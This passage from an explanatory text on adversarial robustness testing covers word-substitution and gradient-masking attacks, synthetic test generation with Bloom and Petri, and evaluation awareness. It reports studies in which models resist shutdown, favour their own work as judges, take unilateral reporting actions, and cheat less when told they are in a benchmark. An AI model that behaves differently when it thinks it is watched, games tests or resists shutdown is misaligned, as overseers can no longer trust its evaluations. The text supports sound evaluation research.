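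Text needs a different search because a word, unlike a number, can't be made slightly larger. The bank's example message had 120 possible synonym swaps, two of which would misroute it, and a program can try all 120 in moments. But suppose the 120 come from 12 words with ten synonyms each, and the tester allows any number of swaps at once. Each word then has 11 options, including staying as it is, so the message has 11¹², or about three trillion, versions.

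Word-substitution programs take a shortcut through these versions. A well-known one is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). In outline, such a program works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The words whose deletion matters most come first.
2. Replace the first word with each of its synonyms, discarding any that don't fit the grammar or that move the sentence too far from its original meaning.
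3. If a replacement changes the model's answer, stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the probability most and go on to the next word.

For the bank's message, this takes at most 12 + 120 = 132 queries after the first, compared with trillions for a full search. But the program can miss words that do damage only in combination. Some programs reduce this risk by keeping several promising versions of the message at each stage. In every case, someone still has to check that the altered message belongs to the same department.

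The fraudster in the bank's threat model has less information, seeing only which department replies, and gets about 20 tries. If the fraudster tried 20 different single swaps at random, they would hit at least one of the two damaging swaps about 31% of the time. The bank's test, which tries one random swap, would hit one less than 2% of the time. Even an attacker who picks swaps at random is therefore a much greater threat than the bank's test suggests, if they can retry.

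### Borrowing failures from another model

Inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. So an attacker can also build a substitute model, use full access to its gradients to find inputs that fool it, and send those inputs to the target.

How well this works depends on the substitute. In an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, changes computed on a copy trained the same way as the target network lowered the target's accuracy to 64.2%, while changes computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images hardly lowered it. A tester who tried only the second copy would have concluded that the network was almost immune. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar to the target as possible and using cases that the substitute gets wrong with high confidence.

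### Upper and lower bounds

If a search finds a damaging change, the model has failed on that item, but a search that finds none may have missed one. The share of items on which a search finds no failure is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Random testing gives a particularly weak bound because it usually misses the rare failures that an attacker looks for.

The exact figure is usually impractical to compute. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the calculation is NP-hard for the usual limits on pixel changes, even for networks with a single layer, so in practice exact methods become far too slow as networks grow. The bank's case is easier if it allows only one swap per message, because trying all 120 swaps gives an exact answer for that message and that list of synonyms.

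A formal certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change in the perturbation set can alter the answer. In the linear example, the largest possible shift is 1.0, so any correctly classified item with a margin above 1.0 is provably safe. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of values each layer could produce. These ranges tend to include combinations that no real input would cause, so the proof may fail for an item that is safe. The share of items with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and is often far below the true value.

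Together, the two bounds can place a model's robust accuracy within a narrow range. For one network that reads handwritten digits, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a certified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from the paper's own attacks. Bounds this close are unusual, and these came from a network trained with certification in mind.

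Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate's proof covers only the particular items tested, not new inputs. Verification software can also be wrong. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a benchmark for such programs revealed bugs in three established ones.

### When gradients mislead

A defence can defeat a gradient search without making the model more robust. For instance, multiplying all of a classifier's internal scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it pushes the reported probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD can't tell which way to change the input. Croce and Hein found a published model that behaved this way. Its accuracy was 79.67% under one form of PGD and 41.16% under another whose loss ignores the scale of the scores.

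Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it, each with a remedy:

- **The defence includes a step with no useful gradient,** such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker runs the real defence but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient.
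- **The defence alters each input at random,** so the gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages over many runs.
- **The defence passes the input through a long loop of calculations,** which makes the gradient vanish or grow enormously. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's developers had set for attackers. Without the extra adversarial training some included, six of the seven had accuracy below 10% under attack. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy.

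Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs, each of which should be impossible if the search is working properly:

- One step does more damage than many.
- An attack without access to the model's workings beats one with full access.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

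The second sign appears in early work by Goodfellow and colleagues. After they trained a network on one-step attacks, its error rate was 17.9% on new attacks made against it and 19.6% on attacks made against a version without this training. The second set of attacks should have been weaker. Carlini and colleagues later warned that such training can cause a network to mask its gradients, and that a one-step attack should never be the only test.

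These signs are useful but not conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs, although the signs don't cover every case of masking. A sign can also appear without masking. On the digit-reading network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's gradient-free search reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while their best gradient search reduced it only to 90.57%. That is one of the signs, yet Athalye and colleagues had seen no masking in this kind of training. A sign is still a reason to search harder, whether or not masking caused it.

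Sometimes the cause is a programming error. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called Sabre, which failed after the evaluators corrected one line of its code. There was already a sign of a problem in the original evaluation, where accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after a one-step attack.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

Carlini and colleagues think standard attacks with default settings are of very limited use against a new defence, because researchers tuned those attacks on older defences. They call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after studying how the defence works. The evaluator should attack the whole system, including any filter in front of the model, and change the attack's loss function if the defence makes the usual one uninformative.

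They also suggest some simple checks. Doubling the number of search steps shouldn't raise the attack's success rate; if it does, the search stopped too early. The same attack should succeed on a similar model without the defence. A defence trained against one attack should be tested with a different one. Each check would have exposed a flaw in at least one published evaluation, but they warn that a useless defence could pass them all.

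*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests thirteen defences this way. The evaluators read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, built an attack around the most promising one, and revised it as they learned more. Croce and colleagues observe that several of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, yet new ones still broke many of the defences. Developers have little incentive to break their own work, so an independent evaluator is preferable. A fixed test set also overstates how robust language-model safeguards are against an adversary who adapts to them.

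### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two evaluators may get different results. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run in the same way, without settings to tune. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four searches:

- Two are versions of PGD with different losses. Both start with large steps, then halve the step size and return to the best point so far whenever progress stalls.
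- The third looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake.
- The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients.

An item counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four searches. This matters because the searches often succeed on different items. One defence had accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% against the four searches separately, but it classified only 18.50% of the images correctly under all four.

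Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give the same answer every time. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Results differed most between searches on a model with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, which scored 89.48% under one version of PGD and 0% under the other.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop, since a standard attack can't test these reliably. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and publish any result that shows a lower accuracy than AutoAttack found.

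Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives recent figures for the most robust model on each of its lists. On two of them, where the limit applies separately to each pixel value, the leaders are:

| Images | Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

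In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, the best CIFAR-10 model under the same limit scored 59.53%, so models have improved. But AutoAttack can still find a change that defeats the leading model on nearly a fifth of all CIFAR-10 images, in addition to the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these scores may not reflect what the best current methods could achieve. They are also upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them.

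### Resistance to other kinds of change

All the figures in that table assume a limit on how much each pixel value can change. An attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot. In the linear example, changing each of ten inputs by 1.0 shifts the score by 1.0, the same as changing all 100 by 0.1. A test that limits the change to 0.1 per input excludes this kind of attack.

Training against one kind of change doesn't reliably protect against others. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced a score for how well a classifier withstands attacks that weren't used in its training. Li (2019) reports in *OpenAI Method Evaluates Model Defense Against Unforeseen Adversarial Examples* that the researchers found robustness gained in training did not transfer broadly, and that improving it for familiar distortions could reduce it for unfamiliar ones. Talluri describes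 a later benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing.

Search methods for these other changes are still improving. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a search for damaging changes to a few pixels and tests it mostly on models from RobustBench. The search was significantly stronger than an established attack of the same type in eight of the 18 main settings and matched it in nine. So some earlier estimates of robustness to such changes were too high.

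A good result on synonym swaps is no evidence of how the model handles added sentences, so the bank's testers have to run a separate search for each kind of change they care about. If a fraudster could use several kinds at once, the testers also have to search for combinations.

### Keeping only the cases that a model fails

A search alters an item until the model fails. Testers can also collect new items and keep only those that a reference model gets wrong, which is called putting a model in the loop.

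*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used human writers to search for a model's failures. The task was inference, as in HANS. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "the passage implies the statement", and wrote a statement that fit the label. The writer saw the model's answer immediately and could keep trying until the model got it wrong. Other people then checked the label. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model. The model used in the first round scored 0% on that round's test set because the set contained only its mistakes.

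Adversarial filtering starts from an existing dataset instead. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which a program repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of the data and tests them on the rest. The program then removes the examples that the classifiers get right most often, because these are the most likely to contain shortcuts. On one inference dataset, filtering lowered a leading model's accuracy from 92% to 62%.

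Both methods make tests harder, but they can also affect comparisons between models. In an invented example, four models take a test of 1,000 items, and the testers keep only the 100 items that model A got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 items | Failures shared with A | Score on A's 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90% | 40 | 60% |
| C | 80% | 50 | 50% |
| D (A retrained with a new seed) | 90% | 80 | 20% |

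A, B and D are equally accurate, yet their scores on the selected items range from 0% to 60%. C is the least accurate of the four, but it scores higher than A and D on these items. If the testers had selected B's failures instead, B would have scored 0% and A 60%.

Phang and colleagues found similar effects in real data when they filtered test sets using 18 different reference models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Stronger reference models produced harder tests, but the choice of reference could change how the tested models ranked. In their smaller experiments on tests written by people, including Adversarial NLI, the reference model did disproportionately badly.

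The filtered sets also contained too many items on which human labellers disagreed. Selecting items that a model fails makes this likely, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model correctly answers all 20 of those items and 95% of the rest. It will appear to fail 69 items, of which 20 have wrong labels and 49 are genuine mistakes. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 2% in the original set to 29% in the selected set.

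In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl object to using this approach to measure ability. They argue that it removes whatever the reference model already does well, even skills essential to the task, so the test wouldn't reveal if a later model lost one of them. The remaining items may also cluster around a few peculiar weaknesses of the reference model.

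Supporters of the approach reply that ordinary benchmarks are also seriously flawed, because models soon score too highly on them for the tests to be informative. Kiela and colleagues designed *Dynabench* (2021), a platform for collecting such items, to run repeated rounds with new reference models, so that no fixed set of old mistakes defines the task for long. There is also evidence that the items are useful for training. Wallace and colleagues collected 20 rounds of inference examples for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022). Models trained on them made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on examples written without a model in the loop.

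These replies justify using a model in the loop to find and repair weaknesses, but they don't make the resulting scores a fair ranking. Kelly and colleagues used five reference models to build *Humanity's First Exam*, but using several models spreads the penalty among them without removing it. It is safer to leave the reference models out of the comparison and also report scores on an unselected sample, which would show whether a model had lost an easy skill.

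The bank faces the same problem with variants it finds by searching its own classifier for failures. If it ran them on a competing product, the competitor would look better than it is, and so might the bank's classifier after retraining. To compare the classifiers fairly, the bank would have to run a new search against each one, starting from the same original messages and allowing the same changes and number of queries.

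## Making test cases with language and image models

The bank's specification calls for 200 full rewordings. A language model can write these because it can replace every sentence in a message and still keep the facts, which fixed rules and synonym searches cannot do. Testers also use generative models to write scenarios from a short description, and to produce images or table rows for conditions that real data rarely covers. This takes much less work than writing cases by hand, but the test results then depend partly on which model generated the cases.

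### Rewriting existing messages

For each original message, the bank's testers list the facts that every new version must keep, such as the amount, the date and who made the payment. They give a language model the message and the list, and ask it for several versions that a customer might send. Reviewers reject any version that drops a fact or adds one. "Someone has used my card" could become "There's a payment here that isn't mine", but not "I think my son used my card", which another department might handle.

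Language models tend to standardise wording when they paraphrase, so it is better to ask for specific kinds of message, such as one typed in a hurry or one from a customer still learning English, and to supply a few real examples of each.

Language models are less suited to small, exact edits. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bloom* that their generator can't guarantee that two test cases will differ by exactly one word. The bank therefore keeps its simple program for letter swaps and uses the language model only for rewordings.

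### Writing whole scenarios with Bloom

Some failures appear only after several messages. A chatbot might respond sensibly to a user's first strange claim but later start to encourage a delusion. To test for this, someone has to write the user's side of the conversation and adapt it to the chatbot's replies.

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, automates this work. The tester writes a configuration file that describes one behaviour, names the models to use and may include example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

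1. Understanding: a language model expands the description into a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might arise and why it matters.
2. Ideation: the model writes scenarios that could bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the tested model's instructions and any tools it can use.
3. Rollout: the model plays the user and invents the results of any tool the tested model calls. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the number of turns reaches a limit.
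4. Judgment: a judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and can also score qualities such as realism. Another model summarises the whole suite.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrated Bloom on 16 models and four behaviours, using Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage. They ran three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To test whether models feed delusions, for example, the simulated user might claim to communicate telepathically with a pet. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. DeepSeek V3 had rates from 70% to 91% on the four behaviours, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 0% on two, 10% on resisting shutdown and 43% on favouring its own work when acting as a judge. Newer models have replaced all of these.

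Nobody knows the true rate of such behaviour, so the researchers couldn't check these figures directly. Instead, they gave Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as treating objects as if they had moral worth, and checked whether Bloom could tell the altered models from the ordinary ones. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with each version and repeated the comparison three times. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For the quirk about objects, the rate was near zero in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

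This was a fairly easy test. Gupta and colleagues used the same description of each quirk to instruct the altered model and to configure Bloom, so the model's behaviour closely matched what Bloom was set up to detect. A quirk that a model learns in training may take forms that no tester thought to describe.

The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations in the same order as they did. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that Claude models made, which probably helped it. Judge models make errors even when the scenario is well written.

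Bloom is meant for behaviours that take judgement to recognise, such as flattery or bias. Gupta and colleagues don't recommend it for checking whether code works or a proof is correct. Because Bloom simulates tools, it can't reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences.

### Exploring with Petri before measuring with Bloom

Bloom requires testers to know what behaviour to look for, whereas Petri, another Anthropic tool, helps them find out. The tester writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model lies to protect its goals", and an auditor model plans and runs a conversation to test this. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge then scores the conversation on many kinds of behaviour to help people find the conversations most worth reading.

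In its first large trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such instructions. Several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for, so the researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time to find out why. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders weren't involved. Some tried to report even harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A tester who had specified the behaviour in advance might never have thought to include a harmless case.

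Petri's scores are a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could plausibly bring out the behaviour, a number that is largely arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a behaviour and Bloom afterwards to measure it. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, connects to Bloom, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

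### Revising a scenario until a model fails

Bloom adapts the conversation to the tested model but does not change the scenario. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) revise the scenario. Their benchmark tests whether an AI agent meets needs that a user would expect it to notice without being told.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, with most of the sound going to the right ear. A good agent switches to mono, centres the balance and then restarts the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. The user doesn't mention any of this, but the agent can discover it by checking the settings.

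A program builds each scenario in a loop:

1. Plan: a language model writes a scenario from a type of hidden need and an invented user, using actions available on a real iPhone.
2. Attempt: one of several leading models tries the task, and the program records what it does. Different models take turns in this role.
3. Refine: if the attempt succeeds, the first model makes the scenario harder, perhaps by adding a deadline or a step that the agent has to verify.

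The loop stops when an attempt fails or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds. The scenario may become unfair instead of difficult, so a person revises each one and two experts check that an agent could discover the hidden need and that most users would share it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then keep a scenario only if at least one leading model fails it and at least one gets full marks, which shows that the task is possible.

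The finished benchmark has 205 scenarios. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. GPT-5 scored 44.9% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 33.7%, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter conclude that this ability doesn't automatically improve from one version to the next. But several of the ranked models helped select the scenarios for difficulty, which may distort the ranking. It also means that 48.3% doesn't estimate success on ordinary iPhone tasks.

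### Generating images and table rows for rare conditions

Sometimes testers know which condition they want to test but have too few real examples of it. In one test set of US census records, only two people were Black and aged 65 to 80. With two people, a model's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), proposed filling such gaps with synthetic rows. Their method, 3S Testing, trains a generative model on the real test set, asks it for many rows that belong to the small group, and measures the tested model's accuracy on those rows. This can seem like getting something for nothing, because the generator has seen only the same two people. But it has also seen everyone else. If income depends on education in much the same way across groups, the generator can learn that relationship from the whole dataset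 and apply it to the small group.

A generator can also learn the wrong relationship. As a check, the method can train several generators from different random starting points and measure the tested model's accuracy on each one's rows. With K generators giving accuracies A₁ to A_K, the estimate and its uncertainty are:

estimate = (A₁ + … + A_K) / K

interval = estimate ± 2 × (standard deviation of A₁, …, A_K)

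In experiments on five medical and financial datasets, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than standard alternatives and contained the true value more often. The true values came from a large held-out set of real data. For groups defined by two features, such as race and age, the accuracy estimates had an average error of 11.9 with synthetic rows and 20.3 with the real test set alone.

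3S Testing can also simulate a change in the population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained models on US cancer patients and estimated how well they would work in the UK. They took only a few features, such as age, from the UK data and used the generator to fill in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 when they used accuracy on the US test set as the estimate and 0.180 when they selected US patients to match the UK figures. The method assumes that the remaining features depend on the known ones in the same way in both countries. It may fail if, say, doctors in the two countries treat patients of the same age differently.

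*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* later put a limit on what any such method can achieve. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) divide all possible inputs into regions and compare the tested model's loss on real and synthetic examples from the same region. Averaged over the regions, this difference is the mismatch, and with unlimited data:

true error ≥ error on synthetic data − mismatch

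If a model gets 12% of the synthetic examples wrong and the mismatch is 5 percentage points, the true error is at least 7%. If the generator also produces each region as often as it occurs in reality, the true error is at most 17%. A better generator narrows this range, but generating more examples doesn't.

In their own method, Hoang Thanh and colleagues generate many rows and keep those that raise the lower bound the most. The tested model does badly on these rows, and about as badly on the nearest real examples. On simulated data and tables, this method gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives they compared it with. However, the calculation requires the real frequency of each region, which they estimate from the generator. If the generator produces a certain kind of customer too rarely, the bound will also give that kind too little weight.

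For images, testers often use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that matches a description. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used one to make ImageNet-D, a test set of familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. They kept pictures that several existing classifiers got wrong and had people check the labels. The accuracy of the models they tested fell by up to 60%. Because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pictures, testers can't use ImageNet-D to estimate how often a model fails, as they can with 3S Testing.

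### Narrow or repetitive cases

A language model that writes 100 scenarios may repeat the same few ideas. A single weakness in the tested model can then cause many failures, as it can with the 50 versions of each story in GSM-Symbolic.

One remedy is to generate more cases than needed and keep a varied subset. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, did this for 16 kinds of risk from AI agents. For each kind, experts wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more based on them. The researchers kept 60 of the 100, discarding poor ones and limiting how many could share a setting, theme or pattern of tool use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter instead used a similarity score to remove near-duplicates.

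Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many scenarios are new and how many are variations. Gupta and colleagues generated six suites with different settings and had a judge model, which wasn't given the settings, rate how varied each suite was. The ratings followed the settings closely. So testers can control variety, at least as rated by a language model, but this experiment doesn't show that a more varied suite finds more failures.

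Gupta and colleagues tried five versions of each scenario. Scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought out the behaviour, and varied most for those in between. Variations are therefore useful for borderline scenarios, where a single version can be misleading.

### Blind spots that the generator and the tested model share

If the bank's classifier and the generator were trained on similar text, both may handle the same kinds of message poorly. The classifier might not label "sum1 had 60 quid off me" as a fraud report, and the generator might never produce a message like it. The test would then miss the failure, however many messages the generator produced.

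One of Bloom's experiments suggests that using generators from several developers widens a test set's coverage but can still leave gaps. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write questions that would reveal political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy, so a mixture would cover more than any one of them. But all four models wrote few questions about culture, the third type in the researchers' scheme. To notice this gap, a tester would have had to count the questions of each type, using a list of types drawn up in advance.

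Jia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 review the scenarios that GPT-5.4 wrote. Using a different model to check the cases can remove bad scenarios, but it doesn't add ones that the generator missed.

Cases from people and real incidents are therefore still necessary. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) combined scenarios from Bloom and Petri with others they wrote based on documented incidents and earlier attempts to make models misbehave. The final set has 904 scenarios, and people reviewed every machine-made one. This is a sensible design, but the evidence that it uncovers shared blind spots is indirect. A direct test would count the failures that each source finds and the others miss.

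### Failure rates that depend on the generator

Even when two generators cover the same topics, their questions can produce different failure rates. In the political experiment, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. Adding two example questions, one from each side, made the new questions more partisan in both directions. A tested model that tends to take sides would probably look more biased on the partisan questions.

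Test results also depend on which model conducts the conversation. Gupta and colleagues had four models use the same scenarios to run conversations with ordinary and altered models. One altered model had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the altered model's average score was only about one point higher than the ordinary model's, compared with about six points for the other three. A tester who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the quirk was barely present. The researchers' impression, however, was that GPT-5 was the best at simulating complex technical settings such as coding.

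The simplest remedy is to give every tested model the same cases from the same generator and to publish the full configuration with the results. This makes the comparison repeatable, but the choice of generator still affects the rates. The tester should therefore vary the set-up and check which conclusions still hold.

Gupta and colleagues measured how often each of four Claude models favoured its own work when acting as a judge, and repeated the test under different set-ups. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every set-up ranks the models identically and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It was only 0.38 when they varied how much the generating model reasoned before writing, a level of agreement that chance could easily produce among four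 models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every set-up, as it had been in Anthropic's earlier, separate test. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but not the order of the other three or any model's exact rate.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can reason about its situation may notice that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is unlikely to affect the bank's classifier, which only picks a department, but it is a growing problem in tests of chatbots and agents. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

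Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to study Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of conversations from its automated audit, these tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect on behaviour, or even its direction.

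*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test in which an agent can cheat on its task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, but it suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

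Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse at OpenAI. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test for reasons that wouldn't arise in real use. Since the bias can go either way, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate.

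The usual way to keep models from recognising a test is to make the scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the instructions to remove implausible details and added a classifier that sends the auditor's unrealistic messages back for rewriting. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. The new instructions alone cut it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. But Anthropic counted only cases in which the model mentioned the test in its reasoning, so unstated awareness may have fallen by less. The changes also made the opportunities to misbehave so subtle that some models missed them. This lowered the rate of one kind of risky behaviour but did not show that the models were safer.

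Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism without relying on the tested model's statements. A judge model was shown a test conversation next to a real one and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. With ordinary Petri conversations about coding, the judge picked the test only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. The tested model cheated about as often in the more realistic conversations as in the others, so the artificial details don't seem to have affected the result much in this case.

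Realistic details are not enough to make an unusual situation look real. Kissane and colleagues also tried a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. The judge almost never took the scenario for a real conversation, even when it included real prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised the share judged real to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which users made harmful requests.

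People may be easier than models to convince that a scenario is realistic, or they may just be harder to survey well. Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 100 scenarios and report an overall realism of 4.10 out of 5, but that average includes ratings of clarity and importance. Plausibility and naturalness, the two ratings closest to realism, were the lowest, at 3.86 and 3.91. A high rating from people also doesn't show that a scenario would fool a model.

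Where realism isn't enough, developers can compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference. The comparison shows how far off the test is and in which direction, but only once people are using the model. Before a launch, developers have to rely on the difference measured for earlier models, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests that this difference can change from one version to the next.

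## Checking the test cases and the grading

The classifier can seem to fail a test because the test case or the grade is wrong, and the final score doesn't distinguish these errors from real failures. Suppose a language model rewrites "I didn't make this payment" as "I didn't mean to make this payment", but the case is still labeled fraud. The classifier is then marked wrong for correctly keeping the message away from the fraud team. Even when the test case is sound, the grade may be wrong, especially if another model does the grading.

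### How bad cases lowered the bank's score

The bank needed 800 valid variants, one of each kind for every original message. It had to generate 1,000 to get them, because reviewers rejected 200 along the way and the testers replaced each rejected variant. The classifier had already processed all 1,000, so the bank can see how the invalid ones affected its score:

| Variants | Scored as correct | Scored as errors | Total |
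|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Invalid | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| All | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Without the review, the bank would have reported 76% accuracy on the variants. Accuracy on the valid variants was 85%. A fifth of the variants were invalid, but they produced half of the apparent errors.

Invalid cases tend to be more common among a model's errors, just as wrong labels are when testers keep only the items that a model fails. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) shows this in film reviews. People and programs swapped words in the reviews to fool a sentiment classifier, and other people then judged the sentiment of the results. When people made the swaps, 58% of the reviews that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't fool it. For one of the programs, the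 figures were 82% and 97%.

Checking only the classifier's errors biases the score upwards. If the bank had removed the 120 invalid variants from the errors but left the other 80 among the correct answers, it would have reported 760 out of 880, or 86.4%. Reviewers should check every variant, or a random sample, without knowing how the classifier answered.

### Automatic filters

A program can easily reject variants that are empty, cut off mid-sentence or identical to the original. The bank's program also rejects any rewording that omits an amount or date on the list of facts to keep.

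Other models can check for changes of meaning, but less reliably. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model to fool a sentiment classifier and applied five filters to its output:

- The probability that the new sentence contradicted the original, as estimated by another model, had to be below 0.2.
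- A score for similarity of meaning had to be at least 0.8.
- The estimated probability that the sentence was acceptable English had to be at least 0.5.
- The length had to be within 30 characters of the original.
- The new sentence couldn't begin or end with an added contrast such as "however".

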